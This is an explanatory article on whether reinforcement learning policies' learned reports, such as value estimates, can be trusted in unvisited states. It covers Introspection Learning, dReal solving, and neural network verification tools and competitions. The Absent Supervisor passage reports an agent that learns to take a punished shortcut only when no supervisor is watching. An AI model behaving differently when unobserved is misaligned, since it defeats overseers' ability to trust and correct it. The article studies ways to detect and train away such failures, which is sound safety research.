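# Can a policy's own learned representations be trusted to report its behaviour in states it never visited?

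## What does it mean to ask a policy about states it never visited?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a number called the reward scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the program to collect more reward. This produces a *policy*, a function that maps each situation to an action or to probabilities over actions. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and nobody can tell how it will behave by reading its thousands or billions of numbers. People usually find out by running the policy and watching it. The alternative is to ask it, which means computing an answer about what it would do, either from the network itself or from something trained alongside it. Such answers would be most useful for situations that never came up in training, because nobody has watched the policy there, but those are also the situations where there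 is least reason to trust them.

### A policy small enough to describe in full

*Lunar Lander* is a practice task in Gymnasium, a public library of simulated environments. A program steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad at coordinates (0, 0). The *state* is a list of eight numbers: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, angle, angular velocity, and one number per leg that is 1 when the leg touches the ground and 0 otherwise. The program can take four *actions*: do nothing, or fire the left, main or right engine. After each action the simulator computes the next state, and this step is called a *transition*. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in a run. Reward rises as the lander gets closer to the pad, slower and more level. Each frame of firing the main engine subtracts 0.3 points. A safe landing adds 100 points, and a crash subtracts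 100.

Serrano and Warren (2019), in *Introspection Learning*, trained a policy on this task. The eight state variables feed a layer of 32 nodes. Each node multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds them up and squashes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. A second layer of 32 nodes does the same with the outputs of the first, and a last layer turns the result into four numbers, one per action. The network has 1,476 adjustable numbers, including a constant term for each node. One run of the network on one input is a *forward pass*, and it gives the network's actual output for that input. The 64 values that the two middle layers produce are the *hidden activations*.

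Each of the four outputs in this design is itself a prediction: the future reward that the lander would collect if it took that action now and followed the policy from then on. The policy takes the action with the highest output. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the true value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ as

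$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k R(s_{t+k}) \;\middle|\; s_t = s\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. (Serrano and Warren set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its face value.) That true value is a fact about the policy and its environment. A *value function*, in the sense that matters for questioning a policy, is a learned estimate of it, and an estimate can be wrong.

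### Possible, reachable and visited states

The *state space* is the set of all inputs the policy could in principle receive. For the lander, Gymnasium allows positions from −2.5 to 2.5, velocities from −10 to 10 and angles of up to a full turn either way. Many of these states never occur. An episode ends once the horizontal position passes 1, so the policy never acts at a position between 1 and 2.5, which is 30% of the permitted range. It also never encounters a lander at the top of the screen with both legs on the ground. The network still returns four outputs for these inputs. The limits are also partly a matter of convention, since version v3 of the environment doubled the permitted velocities and angles.

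*Reachable* states are those that the policy can arrive at by acting in its environment from an allowed start. The lander starts at the top centre with a random push, and the states it can reach from there depend on both the policy and the environment. If the policy always descends slowly, the lander will never be falling fast near the ground. Gymnasium also has a wind option, which is off by default. Turning it on can let a policy trained in still air reach new tilts and speeds with the same weights.

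*Visited* states are the ones the policy encountered during training. They overlap with the reachable states, but neither set contains the other. Early in training, the policy crashed in ways the finished policy never will, and occasional exploratory random actions also took it to states the finished policy doesn't reach. An unusual push at the start can also send the finished policy somewhere no training run went. Six of the eight variables are continuous, so hardly any state recurs exactly, and the distribution over visited states matters more than whether an exact state was visited. A state is *out of distribution* if it was very unlikely or impossible under that distribution, which is a matter of degree.

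Witty and colleagues divide states slightly differently. "On-policy" states are those that the agent meets, with more than some tiny probability, when it follows its own policy. "Off-policy" states are those that only some other policy would meet, and "unreachable" states are valid states that no policy could reach from the start. They use these categories because an outside evaluator may have the training environment but no record of the training runs. An off-policy state might have come up in those runs without the evaluator knowing, so the evaluator can be sure that a state never came up in training only if it is unreachable.

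The visited states are also not a representative sample of the reachable ones, because the policy's own actions largely determine which states it visits. Suppose the lander learns early on to hover, which avoids the crash penalty. Most of its later experience is then hovering, and it gathers almost no data about touching down. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes the general problem: when a policy learns from its own current behaviour, its parameters determine the data it trains on next, and this feedback loop can leave it stuck. The paper's method stores past experience and trains on random samples of it. This smooths out training, but it can't supply states that no version of the policy ever reached.

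Training on an expert's demonstrations has a related gap. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that the learner at first imitates the expert only in the states the demonstrations covered, and its mistakes soon take it outside them. The DAgger algorithm, from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), therefore runs the learner, collects the expert's action for every state the learner reached, adds these pairs to the training data and trains again. This brings the training data closer to covering the states the learner can reach, but adds no data for the rest of the state space.

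An experiment by Witty and colleagues on Amidar, a video game similar to Pac-Man, shows how much the choice of visited states matters. They trained one agent with 50 random actions at the start of every episode, so it visited a wider range of states. When placed in states it couldn't have met in training, this agent collected almost twice as much reward as the standard agent.

### Why anyone would question a policy

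Testing is the obvious alternative, and it is easy in a simulator. On a real vehicle or power grid, gathering experience is risky or expensive, and Serrano and Warren had such cases in mind. Testing alone also can't rule out failures that appear only under rare conditions or after many steps. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives this as the reason for the field of verification.

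The size of the state space makes this worse than it may sound. Cut each of the lander's six continuous variables into 100 intervals. With the four combinations of leg contact, that gives

$$100^6 \times 4 = 4 \times 10^{12}$$

cells. Serrano and Warren capped each training run at 500,000 steps. If every single step had landed in a fresh cell, the run would have touched one cell in eight million. A computer that managed a million forward passes per second would need about 46 days to try one point in each cell, and it would still have checked only one point per cell.

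The grid is arbitrary, and most of its cells are unreachable. With 10 intervals per variable, there are only four million cells, and the same training run could visit at most an eighth of them. But nobody has a list of the cells that matter, and the lander is a simple task. A policy that takes video frames as input has thousands of input variables, compared with the lander's eight.

### Four questions, and what can answer them

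One forward pass on state s shows what the policy would do there, or the probability of each action if the policy is random by design. This is true even if the state is unfamiliar, unreachable or physically impossible, because the network's output for the eight numbers that describe the state determines what the policy would do if it received them.

*In which states would you take action a?* Serrano and Warren, for example, wanted to know whether there was any state with the lander more than 0.25 to one side of the pad in which the network would steer it further away. A forward pass only gives the action for a chosen state, so one can run a great many and hope to find an example. One can also treat the network as a set of equations and search for a solution, as what Serrano and Warren call an introspection oracle does. Both methods query the network that chooses the actions. However, as Serrano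 and Warren point out, a state found by solving the equations may be one that the policy could never reach.

*What will happen if you act from s?* The acting network alone can't answer this, because the outcome also depends on the environment. With a simulator, one can compute the trajectory by alternating forward passes and simulated transitions, and the answer is as accurate as the simulator. Answering the previous questions state by state is not enough. Marzari and colleagues note that a policy can pass a local check at every step and still end in an unsafe state, because small errors add up over a long run.

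Without a simulator, the answer has to come from a learned prediction. The standard one is the value function, though it combines all future reward into one number. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits that number up by time step, so a user can see what to expect after one step, after two, and so on. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a method that gives the probability of reaching the goal and the number of steps it will take.

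A policy's choice of action always has an exact explanation, for example that the third output was the largest because of 1,476 particular numbers. This is nearly useless to people, who want something shorter. *Temporal Policy Decomposition* compares the expected outcomes of the chosen action with those of an action the user proposes. This explanation is as reliable as its predictions of what would happen.

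A different approach starts from records of behaviour. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that lets robots describe their own policies and answer questions from the people working with them. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, extend this work to teams of agents. Their method runs the policies, records which tasks came before which in each run, and looks for the shortest logical formula that separates the cases in which a task was completed from those in which it wasn't. A typical result is that agents 2 and 4 complete task C only after some agent has completed task A, and that task B *may* also have to come first. The "may" means that the runs leave the order of the tasks open. The method has no data on states the runs never reached,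 so the "may" does not cover them.

### Exact queries and reports

Some of these answers are *exact queries*, which evaluate or solve the function that chooses the policy's actions. Others are *reports*, which come from a learned function whose output describes the policy's behaviour, such as a value estimate or a small classifier that reads some property from the hidden activations. A report could be wrong even if the network went on acting exactly as it does, because training made the report agree with the behaviour only on the training data. A forward pass can't be wrong in this way, since it is the behaviour.

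The same network output can both determine a policy's action and serve as a report of what will happen. The lander's policy picks the action with the largest of its network's four outputs, so comparing them shows exactly which action it will take. But the largest output, say 180, is only a report of the reward the lander will go on to collect, and it may be wrong.

Witty and colleagues measured the error in such estimates, using an Amidar agent that worked on the same principle as the lander. In ordinary play its value estimates were close to the truth, and were too high about as often as too low. In off-policy and unreachable states they were always too high. The worst cases came when the experimenters moved the player's starting position or marked a few segments of the board as already done. The agent then mostly stood still, often until the game ended, while its value estimate predicted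 reward that it never received. This shows that a report can be accurate across familiar states and badly wrong in states only slightly different, though one architecture on one game doesn't show that every value function overestimates. A forward pass in the altered states would have correctly given the agent's next action, even when that action was to stand still.

A language model fits the same scheme. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) defines its state as the text so far and its action as the next token (a word or part of a word). A forward pass on a text is therefore an exact query about how the model would continue it. If we instead ask the model what it would do with that text, its answer is a report, which the same network computes from a different input.

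## How can a network be asked where it would take a given action?

A forward pass computes an action from a state. Finding the states that lead to a given action is harder, because many states can produce the same action and nobody can write down the inverse of the lander's network. Serrano and Warren used a *solver*, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities, which software engineers also use to verify code. The solver works from the network's weights alone, so the policy never has to act in its environment.

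### The introspection oracle

Serrano and Warren first define what they want from the solver, without saying how it works. Let $S$ be the set of states, $A$ the set of actions and $\pi$ the policy, so that $\pi(s)$ is the action it takes in state $s$. A question is a set $U$ of state-action pairs. For the lander, $U$ could contain every pair in which the horizontal position is above 0.25 and the action pushes the craft further from the pad. $\mathcal{P}_r(S \times A)$ stands for all the sets of pairs that formulas about real numbers can describe, using sums, products, comparisons and functions such as sin, log and tanh. (The experiments used only polynomial equations and inequalities.) An *introspection oracle* for $\pi$ is a function

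$$\omega_\pi : \mathcal{P}_r(S \times A) \to \{\bot\} + S$$

such that, whenever $\omega_\pi(U) \neq \bot$,

$$\big(\omega_\pi(U),\ \pi(\omega_\pi(U))\big) \in U.$$

The oracle takes a question and returns either a state or the error signal $\bot$. If it returns a state, the pair of that state and the action the policy takes there must belong to $U$. The oracle is an exact query because this condition refers to the acting policy itself.

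Serrano and Warren read $\bot$ as a failure to find an example in reasonable time, so a function that always returned $\bot$ would satisfy the definition. They therefore call an oracle *non-trivial* only if it returns a state for at least one question. A solver returns *Sat* if it found an example, *Unsat* if it showed that none can exist, and *Timeout* if it ran out of time. The definition turns both Unsat and Timeout into $\bot$, although only Unsat settles the question. Losing this distinction doesn't matter to someone who only wants examples to train on, but it matters a lot to someone judging whether the policy is safe.

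### How dReal decides a formula with tanh units

To use a solver, one writes the network out as equations. For the lander, with $s$ the list of eight state variables, these are

$$h = \tanh(W_1 s + b_1), \quad k = \tanh(W_2 h + b_2), \quad q = W_3 k + b_3.$$

The $W$ and $b$ terms are the trained weights and constants, $h$ and $k$ are the two hidden layers, $q$ is the list of four outputs, and tanh is the squashing function. We then ask whether any state $s$ in the chosen region satisfies these equations and makes $q_a$ the largest output for an unwanted action $a$.

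The tanh function makes this difficult. Many networks instead use ReLU units, which output the larger of 0 and their input. These networks are piecewise linear, and Dathathri, Gao and Murray translate them exactly into linear formulas in *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation*. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) point out in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* that efficient algorithms exist for linear formulas, but that no algorithm can decide every formula once sine is allowed. They get around this by accepting a small, controlled error in one of the two possible answers. dReal, the solver that Serrano and Warren used, implements this idea and handles tanh, sine and other common nonlinear functions.

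The user picks a small number δ, which is 0.001 by default. dReal returns either "unsat", meaning that the formula has no solution, or "δ-sat", meaning that a relaxed version of it has a solution. The relaxed version replaces $f(x) = 0$ with $|f(x)| \leq \delta$ and, in effect, $g(x) \geq 0$ with $g(x) \geq -\delta$. The guarantee requires every variable to have a bounded range, and the lander's permitted positions, speeds and angles are bounded. *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (2012), which Serrano and Warren cite for the existence of useful oracles, also covers formulas containing "for all", but their questions only need "there exists".

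The solver searches over boxes, which give a range for each variable, rather than single points. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with the equation $x - y^2 = 0$, where $x$ lies between 1 and 2 and $y$ between 0 and 4. If $y$ were between 2 and 4, then $y^2$ would be between 4 and 16, and $x - y^2$ would be between −15 and −2. That range doesn't include zero, so the solver can narrow $y$ to between 0 and 2. A tanh unit is easy to handle this way because the function always increases. If its input is between −1 and 0.5, its output is between about −0.76 and 0.46. When the solver can't shrink a box any further, it splits the box in two and continues with each half. It discards a box once the ranges rule out a solution, and it returns δ-sat when it reaches a very small box that it can't rule out.

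Unsat answers are correct because the range the solver computes for a box always includes every value the function takes there, and perhaps some it doesn't. The solver therefore never discards a box that contains a solution, so if it has discarded every box, there was no solution.

The same slack can produce a false Sat. Suppose that throughout some tiny box the policy steers towards the pad, but at some point the output for steering away comes within 0.0005 of the output for steering towards it, without reaching it. The correct answer is Unsat, but the relaxed question has a solution, so dReal may return a state from the box as an example. Running the network once on that state gives the four outputs and shows that the policy would steer towards the pad. Serrano and Warren treat such a case as $\bot$. Every example that passes this check is as certain as any other forward pass.

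Checking an Unsat answer takes more computation. dReal can write out a proof for a separate program to verify, but that program may never finish. *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions* (2014) reports that some Unsat answers were hard to check because basic facts about nonlinear functions are easy to establish numerically but hard to prove symbolically. Trusting an Unsat answer therefore means trusting the solver's code as well as the theorem behind it.

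### From answers to training data

Serrano and Warren wanted the examples mainly as training material. Their algorithm, Introspection Learning, adds one step to ordinary reinforcement learning. It needs a prepared list of questions, a schedule, a cutoff for the average reward, and a learning method that can use experience which the current policy didn't collect itself. On the lander it runs as follows:

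1. Train as usual, storing each transition in the *replay buffer*, a memory of up to 100,000 past transitions from which the learning method draws its training samples.
2. Every 100 episodes, check whether the average reward over the last 100 is still below the cutoff. If it has passed the cutoff, stop asking questions and only train.
3. Otherwise, put each question about steering away from the pad to the solver, with a time limit of five seconds.
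4. Add every state found, with the action the policy would take there, to the replay buffer as a *terminal* state with a reward of −100, as if the episode had ended in a crash.

Marking the state as terminal removes the need for a simulator. For an ordinary transition from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the learning method moves the output for the chosen action towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

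where $Q(s', a')$ is the network's output for action $a'$ in the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount. (The DDQN method used here divides the choosing and scoring of $a'$ between two copies of the network.) For a terminal state the target is just $r$, so nobody has to find out what the next state would have been. Training lowers the output for the bad action towards −100, and once another action has a higher output, the policy stops choosing the bad one. The method also replays transitions with large prediction errors more often, which favours the added states for as long as their outputs are far from −100.

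One could instead set the simulator to each state found, take the action and record the real reward and next state. This would distort the task less, but it would require gathering the experience that the method is meant to avoid. Serrano and Warren call choosing the questions one of the main engineering challenges. For the lander, they divided the relevant region into boxes by hand and skipped any where no example could exist.

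### When the penalties leave the best policy unchanged

Invented crashes could teach the policy the wrong thing, but Serrano and Warren prove that they don't change which policies are best if two assumptions hold. The first is that a policy is good exactly when it never takes any of a fixed set $B$ of bad state-action pairs. The second, which they call Strong Compatibility, is that every policy that is best under the original rewards is good.

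In the altered task, taking a pair $(s,a)$ from $B$ ends the episode with the reward

$$r^\dagger(s,a) = -1 + \min_{\pi} Q^{\pi}_M(s,a).$$

$Q^{\pi}_M(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward in the original task $M$ after taking $a$ in $s$ and then following policy $\pi$. The new reward is therefore one point lower than the worst that could have followed. A policy that was optimal before never takes a bad pair, so its return doesn't change. Policies that do take bad pairs were already suboptimal, and the change only lowers their return, so the same policies remain optimal.

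Elsewhere Serrano and Warren warn that treating the found states as terminal will alter the optimal policy, and this is true when one of the theorem's assumptions fails. Strong Compatibility looks doubtful for the lander. A craft at position 0.3 that is rushing back towards the pad may need an outward push to slow down. If the question counts that push as a bad action, the best policies sometimes take a bad action. The fixed penalty of −100 also doesn't follow the formula. A lander that drifts away from the pad and then crashes loses points for both, so its total can be lower than −100. The theorem therefore explains why the method can be harmless, but doesn't establish that the method was harmless on this task.

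### Results on three small tasks

The networks for all three tasks had the same hidden layers as the lander's. On Lunar Lander, Serrano and Warren did twenty runs with Introspection Learning and twenty with the underlying learning method alone (the baseline), using the same random seeds for both. The task counts as solved when the average reward over 100 episodes reaches 200. Introspection Learning solved it in a mean of 893 episodes, while the baseline on average did not solve it within 500,000 steps.

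They also saved the networks' weights during training and later tested them on questions, allowing ten seconds for each. The upper two rows of the table show results at four points during training for questions taken from those used in training, and the lower two rows show results for a different selection of questions. All results are averages over twenty runs.

| Questions | Agent | Unsat | Sat | Timeout |
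|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | Baseline | 6.25% | 68.1% | 25.6% |
| Used in training | Introspection Learning | 23.96% | 42.1% | 34.0% |
| Different selection | Baseline | 83.3% | 1.4% | 15.3% |
| Different selection | Introspection Learning | 85.3% | 0.6% | 14.2% |

Unsat is the desired result here because it means that no state in the region makes the policy steer away from the pad. Introspection Learning almost quadrupled the share of Unsat answers on the training questions. Even so, the solver returned Unsat for fewer than a quarter of these questions, though the agents had trained on them, and it still found bad states in 42%. The share of Sat answers fell by 26 points, but about 8 of those points went to Timeout, which leaves the question unanswered. Results also varied a lot between runs. Sixteen of the twenty baseline runs had no Unsat answers, compared with six with Introspection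 Learning, and the baseline did better in two of the twenty pairs of runs.

The gain on the different selection was only two points, and Serrano and Warren say the improvement depends heavily on which questions the agent trained on. But the baseline on that selection was already 83.3%, which left little room for improvement, and the share of Sat answers fell by more than half. These numbers are weak evidence either way on whether training against one set of questions helps with others.

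The other two tasks take place on small grids where only a few squares mattered, so a forward pass on each was enough and no solver was needed. In Cliff Walk, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping off a row of cliff squares. At every training step, Serrano and Warren counted the squares from which the policy would have stepped off, and added up the counts. Over five runs each, the total averaged 112 with Introspection Learning and 29,501 without it. The total can grow without the agent falling, because a policy that would step off from five squares adds five at every step, even when the agent is nowhere near them. The agents learned at similar speeds, solving the task in 208 and 229 episodes respectively. Part of the gap in the counts must also come from the designers telling one agent where the cliff was, while the other had to fall off to find out.

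In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut to the goal runs through a punishment square. An agent that crosses it loses 30 points when a supervisor is present and nothing extra when the supervisor is absent. The baseline learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. The agent trained with Introspection Learning did not; it received a penalty of 100 for that move whether or not the supervisor was present. Strong Compatibility fails because taking the unsupervised shortcut is the best policy under the original rewards, and the method was used here to change which policy is best.

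### States the lander may never reach

The agent would take the action in any state the solver finds, but Serrano and Warren acknowledge that it may never be able to reach that state. For example, the solver could return a lander high above the ground with both legs touching the ground, or one falling faster than the policy ever lets it. They describe the solver's examples as "on policy" but not necessarily "on trajectory".

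This affects Sat and Unsat differently. An Unsat covers every state in the region, reachable or not, so it holds wherever the lander starts and whatever wind it meets. A Sat proves that the network responds badly somewhere in the region, which may be harmless if the lander never reaches that state. Some of the 42% in the table could consist entirely of unreachable states. Training on them may still be worthwhile if the correction spreads to similar states that do occur, but it can also bias the policy towards situations that don't matter. Serrano and Warren considered processing the examples to reduce this bias but found it unnecessary in practice. For future work, they proposed analysing whole trajectories, which would show how the agent gets into trouble as well as where.

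### Proofs that later training undid

For the Introspection Learning agents, Serrano and Warren noticed more Unsat answers at the beginning of training than at the end, although one would expect the number to grow. They suspect a combination of the query schedule and *forgetting*, in which later training changes a network's weights and it loses something it had learned. They think the lapses were probably in states that the current policy no longer reached, since the agents were typically very good at landing by the end.

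This could happen because the questions stop once the average reward passes the cutoff. After that, the replay buffer fills up with ordinary flights, and a standard buffer eventually drops the added states. The network uses the same weights for all states, so each adjustment that improves a normal landing also shifts the outputs for states far from any landing, and no remaining data would correct the shift.

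The evidence for this is thin. Serrano and Warren plot the Unsat count for one run that they consider typical. That run has no Unsat answers on the training questions at any of the four points in their table, so the plot must draw on other questions or other moments. A lower Unsat count also doesn't necessarily mean worse behaviour. The policy could still be acting well, but if the proof now takes more than ten seconds, an Unsat would become a Timeout.

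An Unsat result applies only to the weights that the solver examined. If training continues, the result may no longer hold, even if landing scores are good, so the queries need to be repeated on the final weights. The same is true of any method that finds bad cases and trains them away, an approach now known as *counterexample-guided repair*. Boetius and Leue (2024) list several ways of removing the bad cases, including extra training data, constrained optimisation and specialised network designs. Introspection Learning uses extra data, which by itself doesn't guarantee how the network will behave afterwards. A US patent, *Solving based introspection to augment the training of reinforcement learning agents* (2023), covers the same procedure for robots and autonomous vehicles, where relying on an outdated proof could do more damage than in a simulated landing.

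### Asking for the whole set of states

An introspection oracle returns a single state, as a list of eight numbers. Someone who asks when the lander fires its main engine probably wants a description of all the states where it does. Dathathri and colleagues compute such a description from the network itself, for piecewise-linear networks. They work backwards from the output and, at each layer, look for a simple region that contains every input leading to the chosen action but excludes a sample of inputs known to lead to other actions. This gives an outer bound on the set of states where the network takes the action, and a similar procedure gives an inner bound. The network never takes the action in states outside the outer bound and always takes it in states inside the inner bound.

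Dathathri and colleagues tried this on a small network trained to classify points in the plane by quadrant, which had 99.65% accuracy on held-out data. The outer bound for the third quadrant consisted of five simple shapes and the inner bound of two. Both bounds showed that the network misclassified parts of the third and fourth quadrants, while the accuracy figure doesn't show where the errors are. They also extracted a compact rule for what makes the cart go left from a policy for balancing a pole on a cart. The rule achieved a perfect score when used to control the cart in place of the policy.

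Hayes and Shah answered the same kind of question in 2017 without looking inside the network. Their system builds a model of the policy from observed states and the actions taken in them. To answer "when do you do X?", it gathers the states in which the model contains X and looks for a short description that fits them, in terms the person already knows. This works for hand-written control code and lookup tables as well as neural networks, and Hayes and Shah meant it to help non-experts find faults. The system uses only states the robot reached, so it avoids the problem of impossible examples.

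But its answers depend on which flights were recorded. Suppose the lander fired its main engine whenever it was falling fast near the ground in those flights. "When I am falling fast near the ground" would then be a correct summary of them. It would also seem to cover fast falls with the craft tilted sideways, even if no recorded flight included one and the network would do something else there. Nothing in the record could contradict the summary, but a solver could search the tilted states for a counterexample.

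Later work on explaining agents also uses the word "introspection" for this approach. Sequeira, Yeh and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning through Introspection*, analyse the history of an agent's interaction with its environment to find notable aspects of its behaviour. Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues (2022), in *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, train a generative model on observations and variables describing the agent's behaviour, then use it to produce new situations that are meant to be both unseen and plausible. This could help with the unreachable states that a solver returns, but it adds a second learned function. A forward pass would show what the policy does in a generated situation, but the claim that the situation could occur would still rest on the generative model.

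## What do exact answers about a network leave out?

The questions that Serrano and Warren put to dReal belong to the field of neural network verification, which has held a yearly competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools in the latest round answered questions about a network tens of thousands of times larger than the lander's. These answers are exact, but they can still mislead someone who takes "no bad input in this region" to mean that the policy is safe, or "here is a bad input" to mean that the failure will happen.

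### Checking a single step

Marzari and colleagues use the term *step-wise* verification for questions about a single choice of action. Such a question consists of the network $f$, a region $X$ of inputs and a set $Y$ of unwanted outputs. The policy violates the requirement if

$$\exists x \in X : f(x) \in Y.$$

In their example, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead. $X$ contains every sensor reading within a small margin of the reading for that situation, and $Y$ contains every output that makes the robot drive forward. A tool can search directly for a violating input, or it can compute bounds on the network's outputs over $X$.

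The direct method is *satisfiability search*. Once we fix whether each ReLU unit passes its input on or outputs 0, only linear formulas remain, and these are quick to solve. But a solver may have to consider every combination, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains, and 300 units have $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, reduced the work by delaying the choice. Their solver keeps a trial value for every variable, even if some values contradict each other. According to *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), it then repairs the inconsistent units one at a time, though a repair may break something else. If all the units become consistent, the trial values are a counterexample. The solver can also split a unit into its two cases and continue with two smaller problems. In the worst case,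 the number of splits still grows exponentially.

The other method is *bound propagation*. Like dReal with its boxes, it computes a set that contains every output the network gives on $X$, and usually some others. If this set doesn't overlap $Y$, no input in $X$ violates the requirement. If it lies entirely inside $Y$, every input does. If it overlaps $Y$ only partly, the tool has to tighten the bounds to determine whether any input violates the requirement.

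### Interval bounds by hand

Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

$$a = \max(0,\, x+1), \qquad b = \max(0,\, x), \qquad y = a - 2b.$$

Suppose the policy takes an unwanted action whenever $y$ exceeds 1.6. But $y$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from −1 to 0 and then falls back to 0, so it never triggers the action.

To get interval bounds, we work out the range of each unit separately. Here $a$ lies between 0 and 2, and $b$ between 0 and 1, so $y$ is at most $2 - 0 = 2$ and at least $0 - 2 = -2$. The upper bound is more than 1.6, so it doesn't rule out values of $y$ above 1.6. It is too high because it combines $a = 2$, which needs $x = 1$, with $b = 0$, which needs $x \leq 0$.

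Splitting the region rules out such combinations, because the ranges of $a$ and $b$ shrink with the range of $x$:

| Range of $x$ | $a$ | $b$ | Interval bound on $y$ | Actual range of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −2 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
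| 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |

The first split is enough to complete the proof for the left half. Splitting the right half once more leaves no piece with a bound above 1.6, which completes the whole proof. This takes little computation with one input, but with 30 inputs, halving every range just once produces about a billion pieces.

Most of the leading tools need fewer splits because they carry linear functions of $x$ through the network instead of plain numbers. The graph of $b$ has a kink at 0, but between −1 and 1 it stays between two straight lines:

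$$\tfrac{x}{2} \;\leq\; b \;\leq\; \tfrac{x+1}{2}.$$

Since $a = x + 1$ on the whole region,

$$y \leq (x+1) - 2 \cdot \tfrac{x}{2} = 1, \qquad y \geq (x+1) - 2 \cdot \tfrac{x+1}{2} = 0.$$

This is the exact range, and we got it without splitting. But the bound depends on which line we choose. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower limit for $b$, and a slope of 0 would only have given $y \leq 2$. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, improves its bounds by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment used to train networks, and splits when that isn't enough.

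### Why no tool is fast on every network

Marzari and colleagues credit *Reluplex* with showing that step-wise verification is *NP-hard*. A method that was fast on every network would therefore also give a fast way to solve a large class of well-known problems. Nobody has found a fast method for those problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

One of these problems, 3-SAT, asks whether we can set a list of true/false variables so that every clause holds, where a clause looks like "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". We can turn it into a question about a network. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit

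$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - x_1 - (1 - x_2) - x_3\big)$$

outputs 0 if this clause holds and 1 if it fails. Let the first output be 1 minus the sum of all such units, so that it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. Let the second output add up $x_i - \max(0, 2x_i - 1)$ over all the variables. For inputs between 0 and 1, this sum is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. Asking whether some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 is then the same as asking whether the formula has a solution.

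The 2026 competition included 100 networks built on this principle, with up to 100 variables each, and four tools solved them all. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so it doesn't tell us how long a particular trained policy will take to analyse.

### What the tools can handle in 2026

α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Some of its results were:

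| Network | Size | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, turn advice for avoiding aircraft collisions | 300 units, 5 inputs | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16, image classifier | 138 million parameters | 18 of 18 |
| Two CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 160 of 200 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 123 of 200 |

ACAS Xu shows how much the tools have improved. Questions about it originally took between seconds and days to answer, and some runs never finished. The competition allowed 116 seconds for each question.

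The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times larger than the transformers, but α,β-CROWN answered every question about it. Each question concerned small changes to one photograph. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound with straight lines, and the people who set the transformer questions had also removed the easy ones. Language models have billions of parameters, so even these results are far from a proof about a language model.

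Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. This result is hard to assess because the question-setters had removed nearly every case with a known counterexample, so a false claim of proof would probably go undetected.

When an exact answer takes too long, a tool can give a weaker one. Marzari and colleagues describe PT-LiRPA, which bounds the probability that an input from a given region leads to an unsafe action. A region can pass this check and still contain a small area of inputs that lead to unsafe actions.

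### Finding every bad state instead of one

*Enumeration* methods look for the whole set of states that lead to an unwanted output, as Dathathri and colleagues did with their inner and outer bounds:

$$\Gamma = \{x \in X : f(x) \in Y\}.$$

A designer could use $\Gamma$ to decide where to collect more training data, or to block the policy from acting in the states in $\Gamma$. But computing $\Gamma$ is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula, which seems to be much harder than finding one. Exact methods also tend to break the set into so many pieces that they run out of memory, and a person couldn't make sense of the result.

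Approximate methods are much faster than exact ones. On a network for avoiding aircraft collisions, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while the approximate method PREMAP covered 90.8% of the bad region in 12.8 seconds. On a Lunar Lander policy, PREMAP covered 75.1% in 85 seconds without including any good states, and a sampling method, ε-ProVe, covered 76.5% in 12 seconds with an error of 0.5%. A designer who blocked all the states found by either method would leave about a quarter of the policy's bad region open.

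The size of $\Gamma$ also doesn't measure how often flights go wrong. If $\Gamma$ fills 2% of the region, the lander may spend most of its time in that 2%, or never enter it.

### From one step to a whole flight

Suppose the solver returns a state in which the policy steers away from the pad. *Multi-step* verification addresses whether the lander can reach that state and what happens next, by treating the policy and a model of its environment as one system.

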